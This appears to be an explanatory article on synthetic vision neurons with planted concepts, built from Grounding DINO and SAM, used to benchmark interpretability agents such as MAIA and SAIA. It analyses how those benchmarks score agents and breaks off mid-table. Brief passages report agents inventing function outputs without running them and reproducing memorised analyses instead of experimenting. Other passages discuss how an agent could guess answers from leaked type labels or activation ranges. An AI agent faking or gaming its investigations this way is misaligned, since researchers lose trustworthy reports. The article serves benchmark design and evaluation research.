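# Synthetic vision neurons with known selectivity as tests of multimodal interpretability agents

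## Vision neurons, their descriptions, and the need for a known answer

A synthetic vision neuron is an artificial unit that takes an image and returns a number according to a rule its makers chose in advance, such as returning a high number whenever the picture contains a dog. Researchers build these units to test interpretability agents, which are language models that use tools to run experiments on parts of another model and then describe what those parts do. Researchers can grade an agent's description of a synthetic neuron by comparing it with the chosen rule, which they can't do for an ordinary neuron in a trained network because nobody knows the correct description.

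### Neurons, activations and selectivity

A neural network that processes images is a long chain of simple calculations arranged in layers, and a neuron is a point in that chain that outputs a single number, called its activation. The activation changes with the image, and a higher value means a stronger response. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them together. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons in the layers of these models known as multilayer perceptrons. Such a layer takes the list of numbers h that represents a patch, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a learned offset b and applies a nonlinear function φ to every entry, giving m = φ(Wh + b). Each entry of m is one neuron. The vision models in the study have roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters and between 40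 thousand and 600 thousand neurons each, far too many for people to inspect by hand.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that takes the network's input and returns one number. A real neuron and an artificial unit wired to an object detector both fit this definition, so the same describer can work on either.

A neuron is selective for a concept when its activation is high on images that contain the concept and low on images that don't. Some real neurons are selective in this sense, but many aren't. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes one unit that fires for long, thin objects and another that fires for dog faces and cupcakes. The project page shows a unit that responds most strongly to birds and poles. A common explanation for such mixtures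 is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must help represent several features. Dravid and colleagues report that the neurons that recur across independently trained models become more selective as models grow, but make up a shrinking share of the total.

### What the top images leave open

Researchers usually find out what a neuron does by running a large, fixed set of images through the network and looking at the ones that activate the neuron most, called its exemplars. Hernandez and colleagues define the exemplar set as every input x for which the activation f(x) exceeds a threshold η. In practice they keep the top 15 images, each with a mask that marks the regions where the neuron fired.

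Suppose all 15 show a dog on grass. The neuron may detect dogs, or grass, or only dogs on grass. If dogs and lawns keep turning up together in the image collection, looking at more of the top images won't help much. Two new pictures would, one of a dog on a kitchen floor and one of an empty lawn:

| Dog on a kitchen floor | Empty lawn | What the neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | dogs |
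| low | high | grass |
| low | low | dogs on grass |
| high | high | dogs or grass, either one alone |

A mask shows where the neuron fired, but not what else had to be in the picture for it to fire there. For example, Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron in a scene-classification network that activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals nearby. Somebody who looked only at the highlighted regions would describe the neuron's selectivity as "grass".

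The images that would settle such a question may rank lower. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) examines mid-range activations of output neurons on two standard datasets for misleading correlations, and finds examples there that break the pattern the model has learned. In the dog case, these would be the dogs on sand.

Human studies that rate a description against only a neuron's top images can't catch a description that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine testing a neuron that fires on pets with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three, and a rater shown only those would agree every time with the description "animal". So "animal" gets a perfect score for recall (the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept), just as "pet"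 does. The error appears only in the other three images, which show animals but don't activate the neuron. Dividing the number of images where concept and activation coincide by the number where at least one of them occurs gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a worse result from a text model. In a 2021 experiment, Bolukbasi and others showed annotators the top-activating sentences for 25 coordinates of the language model BERT and for 33 random directions in the same space. The annotators found patterns about equally often in both: in 80% of the sets for real coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. The samples were small, the original paper gives no confidence intervals, and the experiment used sentences rather than images.

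### Labelling exemplars and running experiments

Automated describers have taken two routes. One reads the exemplars once and writes a label. The best-known vision system of this sort is MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues built in 2022. They showed the exemplar sets of about 20,000 units, from seven vision models, to paid annotators, three per unit, and asked what the marked regions had in common. On the resulting 60,000 descriptions they trained two models. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for exemplar set E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any neuron at all. Given a new neuron, MILAN generates candidate descriptions and keeps the one with the highest value of

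log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The subtracted term pushes down stock phrases that would suit almost any neuron and so favours specific ones.

On networks left out of its training, MILAN's labels were closer to human labels than those of older methods. They scored 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, while a method that picks one label from a fixed vocabulary scored 0.21 to 0.25. But MILAN missed the cupcakes in the neuron that fires on both dog faces and cupcakes, and it mistook brass instruments for noodle dishes. It labeled a neuron that fires on crowds "athletes", which described the surroundings of the marked region. MILAN also depends on hand-collected annotations, which *CoSy* (2024), a later method for evaluating such descriptions, counts as a limit on its use elsewhere. More important here, MILAN never runs the neuron on a new picture, so if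 the 15 exemplars fit two readings, it cannot rule one out.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, as a language model that can look at a neuron's exemplars, generate new images, edit existing ones and see how the activation changes. If the exemplars show dogs on grass, MAIA can generate a dog on a kitchen floor to test whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) contrasts agents with most automated tools for text models, which attach a label in one pass and have no principled way to test whether it predicts anything. An agent can revise its hypothesis after a failed prediction.

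An agent that can run the right experiment may still not think of it. Language models also don't necessarily write better descriptions than simpler methods. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared popular methods for describing neurons on two vision models, the best overall was one that expresses a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It beat recent descriptions from large language models.

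### Why a real neuron has no answer key

One way to check an agent's description of a neuron is to compare it with human descriptions. But MILAN's annotators looked at the same kind of exemplar sets that MILAN did, so a high score shows that the system interprets the images as people do, and people may have misinterpreted them too.

Researchers can also treat the description as a prediction and check it against activations on other inputs. This is a better test, and it can be applied to any real neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron fired on all the inputs that matched its description and on no others, and found high error rates even for the most confident descriptions. But researchers can't tell from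 a low score on a real neuron whether the description was poor or the neuron does something that no short phrase captures. Huang and colleagues end their paper by asking whether natural language is a good medium for such explanations and whether single neurons are the right thing to explain.

Another option is to take answers from published studies in which people worked out by hand what a component does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports problems with this too. The findings of its agent, which ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to agree with the human explanations. However, the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial cues, without doing the experiments.

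Researchers can remove the main ambiguity by planting the selectivity. They pick a concept or a combination of concepts and build a unit that responds to it, so a short correct description exists by construction. If an agent answers "dogs" for a unit planted with "dogs, but only on grass", it has missed the grass condition. Researchers can also make the rule harder step by step and see where the agent starts to fail. Planted units are less realistic, though, since they are only as complicated as their makers thought to make them. The known answer is also only as reliable as the mechanism that implements the rule, as the first large test of this kind shows.

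### FIND and its planted functions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides over 2,000 functions with known behaviour for language-model agents to investigate: 1,000 on numbers, 1,000 on strings of text, and 275 "synthetic neural modules" that imitate parts of a language model. The modules are the direct predecessors of synthetic vision neurons. Of these modules, 140 respond to a single concept such as road transport or Greek mythology, 60 respond to either of two concepts, and 75 apply a factual relation such as country to capital, in most cases with a built-in exception (for example, no answer for countries in Asia).

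Another language model, Vicuna-13B, runs every module. For a concept module, the prompt instructs Vicuna to answer 1 if the input word relates to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The module outputs s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to the two answers, so the agent receives a value between 0 and 1, much like an activation. To test whether the modules matched their labels, Schwettmann and colleagues gave each single-concept module ten words that people had linked to its concept and ten that belonged to other concepts. The modules averaged 0.85 on the related words and 0.08 on the others. Some individual modules were less reliable. The hiking module averaged only 0.38 on its own words, and the art module gave 0.46 to unrelated words, so an agent that accurately described the art module's behaviour might well not have written "art".

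The procedure worked well in one run on the road transport module. The agent, built on GPT-4, first tested cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house, and only car scored high (0.98). It then tried other vehicles. Bus scored 0.98, bicycle 0.41, train 0.13 and airplane close to zero, and the agent's final description was ground transportation vehicles. The agent was lucky to include "car" in its first six words. Agents in FIND tended to start with simple words like these, which reveal nothing when the planted concept is arachnids or the New York Times.

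For scoring, a separate model received the agent's description and three inputs, of which one fitted the planted function, and had to pick the right one. Chance is 0.33. The GPT-4 results for the modules were:

| How the describer worked | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses all its own inputs | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Model describes ten given inputs, no experiments | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Agent starts from the ten inputs, then experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

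Schwettmann and colleagues label the middle condition "MILAN" because it imitates the one-pass approach, but it uses a language model rather than the vision system described above. The model reads the outputs for ten words, two of them related to the function. Further experiments helped on relations but not on concepts, where the whole gain came from those ten words. Schwettmann and colleagues think the agents didn't search broadly enough, because they often failed to find a starting point but did reasonably well once they had one.

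The scoring was also lenient. The two wrong inputs came from other functions picked at random, so a rough description was usually enough. For the factual relations, agents almost always missed the built-in exception. Relations with an exception still scored slightly higher than those without, probably because only two of the ten test questions involved the exception. In MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Rott Shaham attributes the missed details to too little sampling in the regions where a function behaves irregularly. Across the whole benchmark, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

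The agents in these tests are now outdated. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is several generations old, and the weaker models in the same test sometimes invented the function's outputs without running it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that a few rounds of testing and revision improve on one-pass labels for features of language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes agents that can check on their own whether a model's activations carry some piece of information, then intervene to see whether the model uses it. It also notes that current tools for reading a model's internals have not yet given such agents clear gains, and that an agent restricted to inputs and outputs can still produce valuable explanations.

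The test's design remains more useful than its scores. Schwettmann and colleagues regard FIND as a test of necessary but not sufficient abilities, since it can't show that an agent will discover anything useful about a real model. It also doesn't test vision, because its modules take words and the agents had no images to look at. The MAIA paper extended the idea to images by replacing Vicuna with an object detector.

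## How a detector and a segmenter are made into a neuron

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) builds its synthetic vision neurons from two existing models. Grounding DINO, an object detector, takes an image and some text and draws boxes around whatever matches the text. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) then traces the outline of the object inside each box. To make a neuron for tails, the researchers give the detector the word "tail". This requires no training, and the same word is the correct answer when an agent is tested on the neuron.

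### From a word to scored boxes

Most object detectors can find only categories fixed before training. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open-set detector, which finds objects named by free text. It adds language to several stages of an existing detector. One network turns the image into a long list of vectors that describe its regions at several scales, and the language model BERT turns the text into one vector per token (a word or part of a word). A module called the feature enhancer then updates each list using the other, so the same photograph of a dog gives different image vectors for the text "tail" than for "grass".

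The detector next picks the places worth a closer look. Call the matrix of image vectors X_I and the matrix of text vectors X_T. The first usually has more than 10,000 rows, the second has fewer than 256, and both have 256 columns. Grounding DINO selects

Top₉₀₀ ( max over tokens of X_I X_Tᵀ ).

The product X_I X_Tᵀ contains the similarity between each image vector and each token. The detector ranks the image vectors by their highest similarity with any token and keeps the top 900. Six further layers refine each of these starting points into a box. The detector then compares the refined vectors with the text vectors again to give each box a score between 0 and 1 for each token.

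Because this selection is relative, Grounding DINO produces 900 boxes for every picture, even if the text is "tail" and the picture shows an empty beach. Determining whether there is a tail at all requires a cut-off. The guide Liu and colleagues publish with their code describes two. The box threshold keeps a box if its highest score for any word exceeds that threshold, and the text threshold then determines which words become the box's label.

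Rott Shaham and colleagues set the box threshold to 0.3 and the text threshold to 0.25 and describe these as the recommended defaults, but recommended values vary. The example in the guide by Liu and colleagues uses 0.35 and 0.25. Hugging Face's *Grounding DINO* (2024), the documentation for another copy of the detector, lists a default of 0.25 for both, but its sample code uses 0.4 and 0.3.

For a one-word text, the second threshold has no effect, since a box that scores above 0.3 for "tail" also scores above 0.25. It could matter for the unit whose text is "car window". A box around a whole car might score 0.5 for "car" and 0.2 for "window", so it would get the label "car". The MAIA paper doesn't specify whether the unit would fire on such a box.

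### From a box to a mask

A box around a dog's tail also contains some of the dog's back and some of the lawn. SAM narrows this down to the tail. It is trained to return a sensible mask for any prompt, which can be a point, a box or a rough mask. *Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images for training such models. An image encoder processes the picture once, a prompt encoder turns the box into vectors, and a small decoder combines the two to compute the probability that each location in the image belongs to the object. Kirillov and colleagues suggest pairing SAM with a detector. For example, SAM can outline each cat in a picture when given the boxes from a cat detector.

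A prompt can be ambiguous. For example, a click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. A model with a single output would average the possible masks, so SAM can output three, usually for a whole object, a part and a smaller part. It also estimates how good each mask is. A box is more precise than a click, but a box around a tail can still contain several things to outline.

SAM receives only the coordinates of the box, not the word "tail". If Grounding DINO has put its box around a rope, SAM will outline the rope just as neatly, so a clean mask is not evidence that the unit has found a tail.

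The unit then merges the masks from all the surviving boxes and dilates the result, pushing its edges outwards. Rott Shaham and colleagues do this to make the masks look like those of real neurons. A real neuron in a vision network usually responds on a coarse grid laid over the image, so the region it highlights has only an approximate outline. Without dilation, the sharp edges would make a synthetic neuron easy to recognise.

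### Three pictures and the "tail" unit

Suppose a researcher runs the "tail" unit on three pictures. The scores below are invented:

| Picture | Highest score for "tail" | Output with a box threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat on a windowsill, tail hanging down | 0.52 | tail highlighted, activation 0.52 |
| Same cat curled up, only the tip of the tail showing | 0.28 | nothing highlighted |
| Frayed rope on a wooden floor | 0.33 | rope highlighted, activation 0.33 |

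In the first picture, one of the 900 boxes surrounds the tail and scores 0.52. Another surrounds a curtain cord and scores 0.21, and the rest score lower. The unit keeps only the box around the tail. SAM outlines the tail, and the unit dilates the resulting mask and darkens everything outside it. The researcher gets back the darkened picture and the 0.52 score.

In the second picture, the best box scores just below the threshold, so the unit responds as if the cat had no tail. In the third, the unit fires on a rope because of a detector error. An agent that reported "tails and ropes" would have described the unit's behaviour correctly, but the answer key lists only "tail".

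The result depends on the threshold. Raising it to 0.35 would exclude the rope, and lowering it to 0.25 would include the curled-up cat. The unit's exact rule is "respond if Grounding DINO scores some box above 0.3 for the word tail", and the one-word label summarizes that rule well only where the detector is reliable.

The threshold also removes weak responses. In FIND, the agent that tested the road transport module could tell from the scores that bicycle was a closer guess than train. A vision unit gives no detection for anything the detector scores below 0.3, so an agent that tries a near miss usually can't tell that it was close.

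The paper doesn't state what number the unit returns when no box survives, though zero is the obvious choice, or how it gets a single activation for an image with several surviving boxes. Taking the highest score would match how real neurons are handled, since the agent receives their maximum activation over the image.

Rott Shaham and colleagues describe the activation as the detector's confidence, and in one place as the probability that the concept is present, but "probability" is too strong. In Hugging Face's sample output, the detector finds two cats in a photograph with scores of 0.468 and 0.426. If these scores were probabilities, each cat would more likely than not be something else. A score near 0.5 can be a strong response. The score measures how well a box matches the word, so a large tail needn't score higher than a small one.

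In a real neuron, the activation and the highlighted region come from the same values. In a synthetic neuron, the activation comes from Grounding DINO and the exact shape of the region comes from SAM. A synthetic neuron can therefore return a high activation with a poor mask, which may mislead an agent that relies on the mask to work out what the neuron responded to.

### The same calls as a real neuron

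MAIA investigates a neuron by writing short Python programs. Each program receives an object called `system`, which represents the unit under study. For each image, the call `system.neuron(image_list)` returns an activation and a copy of the image with the responding region highlighted and the rest darkened. For unit 122 in layer 4 of the image classifier ResNet-152, the call runs the classifier and reads that neuron's values. For the "tail" unit, the same call runs Grounding DINO and SAM.

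The agent has the same instructions and tools for synthetic and real neurons, so it can't tell from the way it calls a unit whether the unit is real. This lets the researchers test the same procedure they use on trained networks, which makes a good result on synthetic neurons stronger evidence about real ones. The synthetic units need SAM to match the output of real neurons. A detector alone could supply the activation, but real neurons in this system come with highlighted regions, and several of MAIA's tools describe what is in those regions.

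A synthetic unit's activation values could still reveal that it is synthetic. Its positive activations lie between 0.3 and 1. When Rott Shaham and colleagues tested real neurons, units from the last group of layers in ResNet-152 averaged 7.10 on images that matched MAIA's labels, and units in a late layer of a vision transformer averaged −1.41. An agent that knew the usual ranges might suspect that the unit was synthetic and guess that the answer was a plain noun. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't report that MAIA, which then ran on GPT-4V, did this.

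For a real neuron, MAIA's exemplar tool returns the 15 images from the ImageNet validation set that activate it most. For a synthetic neuron, it returns the 15 images with the highest detector scores from CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web. The agent therefore starts from the tails that Grounding DINO recognises most easily, which are unlikely to include an unusual tail even if the unit responds to it.

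### The planted concepts

The synthetic neurons' concepts come from MILANNOTATIONS, the 60,000 human descriptions used to train MILAN, so they are things people have seen in the exemplars of real neurons. MAIA is compared with MILAN on these synthetic neurons, and the vocabulary shouldn't put MILAN at a disadvantage because it was trained on the same descriptions. The masks might put it at a disadvantage, since MILAN was trained on the highlighted regions of real neurons and the synthetic neurons' masks come from SAM.

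Rott Shaham and colleagues give the size of the set as 85 neurons. The full list in their appendix has 88:

| Type | Number in the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single-concept: responds to one concept | 45 | stripes, tail, pizza, car window |
| Disjunctive: responds to either of two concepts | 24 | truck or train, firework or whisker |
| Context-gated: responds to one concept only if another is present | 19 | dog if there is a leash, grass if there is a dog |

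The list also lacks "trains OR instruments", the main text's example of a disjunctive neuron. It pairs train with truck and instrument with dog instead. The text and the list may describe slightly different versions of the set. Three units hardly affect an average over the whole set, but they could noticeably change a score for the 19 context-gated units alone.

Most of the single concepts are everyday objects. Nine are body parts, such as paws, neck and wing, and a few are colours or patterns, such as blue, spiral and stripes. Dogs appear in eight of the 88 units, including five of the 24 disjunctive ones, so an agent that always tests for dogs early would have some advantage.

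A one-word label can also be ambiguous. One unit is labelled "light", and another is labelled "orange", which could mean the fruit or the colour. Grounding DINO receives only the word, so the unit's behaviour depends on which sense the model has learned to associate with it. Someone who later compares an agent's description with the label "orange" may have the other sense in mind.

Rott Shaham and colleagues checked by hand that Grounding DINO and SAM can consistently segment every concept in the set, but they give no error rates. FIND goes further and reports each single-concept module's average response to related and unrelated words. The equivalent for vision would be to run the "tail" unit on a set of pictures with tails and a set without. The pictures without tails matter because a detector that reliably finds tails may also fire on ropes, and checking that a concept can be segmented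 won't necessarily reveal this.

The detector's published results show why such a check is worth doing. Liu and colleagues measured its average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it draws false boxes. Grounding DINO scored 52.5 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, without having trained on it, and averaged 26.1 on ODinW, a more varied group of datasets. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and the MAIA researchers picked concepts that the detector handles well. Still, it may detect whiskers less reliably than dogs and cars.

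The set also leaves out some kinds of selectivity, such as responses to edges, because each unit needs a reliable detector. Rott Shaham and colleagues suggest that a single model that produces masks directly from text, such as SEEM (*Segment Everything Everywhere All at Once*), might allow richer labels, but they didn't build units with SEEM.

Rott Shaham and colleagues added the synthetic neurons to MAIA's public code six weeks after they released the main program, so other researchers can run the same units. The code sorts them into "mono", "or" and "and", and a user picks units by type and number, such as "mono" units 1 and 8. In the command that starts an experiment, the type replaces the layer name that would be given for a real neuron. Anyone who reuses the code should check that the agent can't read this field, because it would learn from the word "or" that the unit responds to two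 concepts before running any experiments.

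## Rules for combining concepts in one unit

The "or" and "and" in those commands stand for rules that turn two detections into one number. Researchers used logical rules to describe real neurons before anyone built them into synthetic ones. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas use OR, AND and NOT to combine concepts from a fixed list into what they call logical forms. Each concept is itself a logical form, and so is any combination of forms, so forms can nest, as in (dog OR cat) AND NOT grass. For each neuron, Mu and Andreas search for the form that matches it best.

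Rott Shaham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that some neurons respond to complex combinations of concepts, and they built their compound units to imitate such neurons. They work in the opposite direction, picking a rule and then building a unit that follows it. A logical form is only true or false of a picture, but a unit has to return a number, so they also had to decide how strongly each unit responds in each case. These decisions affect the results an agent gets from its experiments.

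### Either of two concepts

Let s_A be the detector's score for concept A in a picture, and s_B its score for concept B. A concept counts as present if at least one of its boxes clears the 0.3 threshold. A disjunctive unit for "A or B" returns:

- s_A if only A is present
- s_B if only B is present
- (s_A + s_B) / 2 if both are present

One of the 24 disjunctive units responds to dogs or cars. Suppose the detector scores a certain dog at 0.8 and a certain car at 0.5:

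| Picture | Activation | Highlighted region |
|---|---|---|
| Dog alone | 0.8 | dog |
| Car alone | 0.5 | car |
| Dog and car | 0.65 | dog and car |
| Neither | no detection | nothing |

Adding the car to the picture of the dog lowers the activation from 0.8 to 0.65, even though the unit is selective for cars. An agent that ran only this experiment could reasonably conclude that cars suppress the response to dogs. If it had instead added the dog to the picture of the car, the activation would have risen from 0.5 to 0.65, and the agent might have concluded that the unit detects cars and that dogs increase the response. The agent needs pictures of each concept alone to find the actual rule.

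The drop equals half the difference between the two scores, (s_A − s_B) / 2, so it is largest when the car is barely detectable. If the detector scores the car at 0.31, the activation falls to 0.555. At 0.29, the car no longer counts as present, and the activation returns to 0.8. A small, distant car can therefore appear to suppress the activation more than a large one in the foreground.

The unit merges the masks of the two concepts, so the highlighted region in the joint picture includes the car as well as the dog. That would be strange if cars suppressed the unit, so an agent that looks at both the mask and the activation value has a reason to test cars separately.

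Real neurons wouldn't usually produce this drop, because MAIA receives only their highest activation in the image. If a neuron fired at 0.8 on a dog in one corner and at 0.5 on a car in another, MAIA would receive 0.8, provided that neither object changed the neuron's response to the other. Rott Shaham and colleagues give no reason for using the mean. If their units returned the higher score instead, the apparent suppression would disappear.

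The mean also affects which pictures become exemplars. A picture with both concepts can't score higher than it would with only the better detected one. For the "firework or whisker" unit, the top 15 might show only fireworks if Grounding DINO tends to score fireworks higher than whiskers.

### One concept, provided that another is present

Rott Shaham and colleagues write their context-gated units as A|B, with the bar that means "given" in probability theory. Such a unit returns:

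- s_A, with A's mask, if both A and B are present
- no detection otherwise

The MAIA paper's appendix describes the A|B rule as logical conjunction. This correctly describes when the unit fires, which is exactly when both concepts are present. But logical conjunction is symmetric, whereas A|B and B|A are different units. The table below compares the "dog, given a leash" unit from the MAIA set with two hypothetical units, its reverse and a symmetric unit that returns the lower of the two scores. The dog again scores 0.8, and the leash scores 0.5.

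| Picture | Dog, given a leash | Leash, given a dog | Symmetric: dog and leash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone | no detection | no detection | no detection |
| Leash alone | no detection | no detection | no detection |
| Dog and leash | 0.8, dog highlighted | 0.5, leash highlighted | 0.5, both highlighted |
| Neither | no detection | no detection | no detection |

An agent that recorded only whether the unit fired couldn't tell these three apart. It could distinguish them by making one object harder to see and measuring how the activation changes. If the leash's score falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the "dog, given a leash" unit still returns 0.8, while the symmetric unit drops to 0.35. Once the leash's score falls below 0.3, both stop responding. If the dog becomes harder to see instead, the "dog, given a leash" unit's activation falls with the dog's score.

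The mask is asymmetric in the same way. It highlights the dog and darkens the leash, even though the unit requires the leash to activate. This resembles the real neuron that activates on grass near animals, and the MAIA set includes a close copy of that neuron, "grass, given a dog".

This rule also differs from the AND that researchers use when they search for logical forms in real neurons. Following the approach of Mu and Andreas, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) combines concept masks with bitwise operations, which apply the logical rule separately at each position in the image. "Dog OR car" covers every position that belongs to either object, just like the merged mask of MAIA's disjunctive unit. "Dog AND leash" covers only positions that belong to both objects, and there may be hardly any. MAIA's unit instead highlights the whole dog when there is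 a leash elsewhere in the image. A position-by-position rule can't reproduce this from the two object masks, because the result at each position depends on the rest of the image.

Because B can be anywhere in the image, the planted rule is often looser than the phrase a person would use for it. A dog asleep under a leash on a hook satisfies "dog, given a leash", although nobody would call it a dog on a leash. The rule for "water, given blue" requires only that Grounding DINO find water and something that matches "blue", so a blue boat on a grey lake could satisfy it even though the water isn't blue.

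The 19 pairs also differ in how much the condition matters. Many photographs of dogs have no leash, so the leash condition changes the response to a lot of pictures. The condition matters less in "bridge, given sky", because most photographs of bridges show some sky, and "bridge" alone would predict the unit's response to nearly all of them. In "cup, given a handle", the condition is part of the object.

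### A discount in place of a switch

MAIA's "dog, given a leash" unit does not respond to an image without a leash, however clearly it shows a dog. Real classifiers often depend on context less strictly. They may recognise a bird in a forest but respond more strongly to one on a beach. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of units whose dependence on context can be adjusted. The benchmark was used to test SAIA, an agent modelled on MAIA that checks its conclusions on new images before it stops.

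Li and colleagues call each unit a model because it imitates a whole object recogniser, such as a bird detector. The agent's task differs from MAIA's in two ways. They tell the agent which object the model is meant to recognise, so the agent only has to find the attribute that affects the score. The model also returns the picture unaltered, with no highlighted region, so the agent has to rely on the scores.

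Each model combines two detectors. Grounding DINO looks for the target object and gives it a score O. If it finds the object, a separate attribute detector determines whether the planted condition holds. For most attributes this is SigLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, with a prompt such as "a red bus". For age and gender it is FairFace, which classifies faces. The model then returns:

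- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the target is absent
- O if the target is present and the condition holds
- (1 − α) × O if the target is present and the condition doesn't hold

The discount factor α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the attribute makes no difference, and at α = 1 a target without the attribute scores zero.

The paper's text describes α differently. Li and colleagues write that the model's score is "discounted by a multiplication factor of α", which would normally mean α × O. An α of 0.9 would then keep 90% of the score, so the attribute would hardly matter. But they also write that higher values of α give stronger reliance on the attribute, and they treat 0.9 as the harsh setting and 0.5 as the soft one. The two statements can't both be true if α itself is the multiplier.

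The formula above comes from a diagram on Li and colleagues' ICML 2025 poster. It is consistent with most of an appendix to their paper, which reports the models' accuracy at different values of α. Accuracy drops by less than five percentage points for α up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5, as expected if a higher α removes more of the score. But the appendix also labels the case without a discount "α=1.0", which is probably a mistake for α = 0.

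Here is what a bird detector with a planted beach condition returns when Grounding DINO gives the bird a score of 0.8:

| Picture | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bird on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bird in a forest | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Beach without a bird | random, 0 to 0.1 | random, 0 to 0.1 |
| Forest without a bird | random, 0 to 0.1 | random, 0 to 0.1 |

Under the literal reading, the bird in the forest would score 0.72 at α = 0.9 and 0.40 at α = 0.5. The two readings agree at 0.5, so the ambiguity matters only for results at 0.9.

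At α = 0.9, a bird in the forest scores at most 0.1, because Grounding DINO's scores don't exceed 1 and the model multiplies them by 0.1. This is within the model's range for pictures without a bird, so the agent can't tell from one low score whether the model missed the bird or detected it and reduced its score. The model behaves much like a context-gated unit for "bird, given a beach", although the MAIA set has no such unit.

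At α = 0.5, birds in forests stand out from pictures without birds, but the effect of the beach is harder to see. Suppose the detector scores a large, clear bird in a forest at 0.9 and a small, blurry bird on a beach at 0.35. The model returns 0.45 for the forest and 0.35 for the beach, so the forest picture scores higher even though it lacks the attribute. An agent comparing these two pictures would get the planted preference backwards.

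More generally, a target without the attribute outscores one with it when its detector score is more than 1 / (1 − α) times as high. That means more than twice as high at α = 0.5, which is quite possible, and more than ten times as high at α = 0.9. In MAIA's units, Grounding DINO discards detections that score below 0.3, so the highest possible score is only about 3.3 times the lowest, and the order can't reverse at α = 0.9.

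An agent can avoid this problem by changing only the background. If the detector gives the bird the same score in both versions, the model's score falls by exactly half when the beach disappears. Comparing averages over many birds also works, as long as the birds on beaches aren't systematically harder to detect.

### The 130 models and their reversed versions

Li and colleagues report 130 models with 18 types of reliance, in four groups. The lists in their appendix contain 131:

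| Group | Number in the lists | Planted conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object attributes | 31 | colour, material | red bus, ceramic vase |
| Context attributes | 40 | setting, state of the object | bird on a beach, vase with flowers |
| Demographic attributes | 30 | gender or age of a person with the object | apron with a woman, glasses with an older person |
| Counterfactual demographic attributes | 30 | the same, reversed | apron with a man, glasses with a younger person |

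The 18 types are five colours, two materials, six settings, one mixed category for the object's state, and the four conditions female, male, young and old. The reversed models use the same four conditions, so they add no new types.

The demographic models mostly follow stereotypes, pairing ties, motorcycles and guitars with men, handbags and hair driers with women, and skateboards with young people. An agent could therefore guess the answer. If Li and colleagues tell it that a model detects aprons, its language model might propose "women in kitchens" before running any experiments. A correct answer would then be weak evidence of the agent's ability to investigate.

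Li and colleagues address this with the counterfactual models, which keep the object and reverse the condition. The apron detector responds fully when FairFace detects a man, and the tie detector when it detects a woman, so an agent that relies on the stereotype gets the wrong answer. Each reversed model has a counterpart with the same target and two detectors, so a gap between the groups can't come from a difference in the objects. SAIA's descriptions predicted the reversed models' responses less well than those of their counterparts. The agent's expectations could explain this, but so could a shortage of suitable images, since an image generator may rarely produce a man in an apron unless the prompt asks for one.

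Li and colleagues also guard against guessing in the colour models by combining each of five objects (bus, umbrella, tie, kite and frisbee) with each of five colours (red, green, blue, black and white). An agent that always guessed the same colour for buses would be right about one bus detector in five. They similarly combine tables, chairs, cats, dogs, vases and wine glasses with each of three settings (a kitchen, a living room and an office), and dogs with three more (a wilderness, a city and a beach).

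The seven models for an object's state have no such protection. They include detectors for a flying kite, an open umbrella, a bicycle with a rider and a keyboard that someone is typing on. Most of these are the states in which the object usually appears in photographs, and no detector prefers a closed umbrella or a kite on the ground, so an agent could get the state right by guessing.

The demographic rule also depends on how the attribute detector works. Li and colleagues describe the condition as the age or gender of the person who interacts with the object, such as the wearer of the apron. But FairFace classifies faces, and its output doesn't identify who is wearing the apron. In a picture of a man in an apron beside a woman in a coat, the model's response would depend on which face the detector used.

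### Two attributes at once

Li and colleagues added ten models that each depend on two attributes. They used five combinations of a target and two attributes and built each combination twice, once with AND and once with OR:

| Target | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | red | city |
| Tie | man | office |
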